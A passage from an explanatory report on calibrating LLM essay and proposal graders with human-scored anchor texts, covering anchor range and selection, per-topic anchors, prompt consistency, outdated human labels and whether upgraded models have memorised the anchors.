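An old score of 7 becomes a plausible 5.8, but a 4 becomes an impossible −1.7. On the other proposals, this conversion increased the average gap between the versions from 0.06 to 0.74 SD. The anchors need to cover the whole range of scores the grader will give.

The anchors also need to include clearly good and clearly bad texts. When Zhang and Yang drew eight anchors at random from their set, 62% of the draws didn't allow a comparison between sound and flawed proposals. Choosing a fixed number from each group avoids this, but makes the anchors less typical of ordinary texts. Zhang and Yang's anchors understated the GPT shift and overstated the Gemma shift, which was 0.30 SD on the anchors and 0.11 SD on the larger set. A team can use such anchors to identify the kind of change, and a random sample of its real texts to measure its size.

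Each kind of text needs its own anchors. The Mistral version that failed on research proposals still worked on computer code, so anchors made of code would have missed the failure. Li's system combines all topics in one set of anchor bets, so it would be slow to detect a grader that had changed on only one topic, like programming. Separate bets for each topic would detect such a change, but each topic would have fewer anchors and need a higher alarm threshold.

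The grader must also score the anchors with the same rubric and prompt as the real texts. When Sunkavalli asked for one overall mark instead of five separate ones on the same essays, the graders' severity changed by −0.79 to +0.41 SD, depending on the grader.

Human scores can go out of date too. If an exam board decides to stop penalising spelling and rewrites its prompt to match, the grader's scores on the anchors will correctly move away from the old human scores, and this will show up as a change in the grader. Li recommends relabelling the anchors from time to time under the current standard.

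A new model may also have seen the anchors in training. It might then score them more accurately than unfamiliar texts, so the anchors would not show how the upgrade affects other scores. Zhang and Yang tested whether models recognised the research proposals by asking for each paper's title and checking the answer. Qwen 3.6 recognised 29% of them and Qwen 3.5 recognised 12%. The two versions' scores differed by 0.155 SD more on recognised proposals, but these were also older and better rated, so recognition may not be the cause. Asking a model whether it knows a text isn't enough, because Gemma 3 claimed to recognise 36% of the proposals without being able to give the correct title.

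Sunkavalli gave the graders the first 150 words of public essays from two collections and checked whether the graders could continue them word for word. None of the 11 graders showed signs of having memorised either collection. The test is weak because a model can learn from a text without being able to recite it.

Private anchors are safer than public ones, but they also become less representative as the real texts change. A team can replace some of them at regular intervals and compare the grader's errors on the old and new anchors. If its scores are much closer to the human scores on the old anchors, it may have been trained on them. The same version of the grader should score both sets at each replacement, so that a difference between the texts isn't mistaken for a change in the grader.
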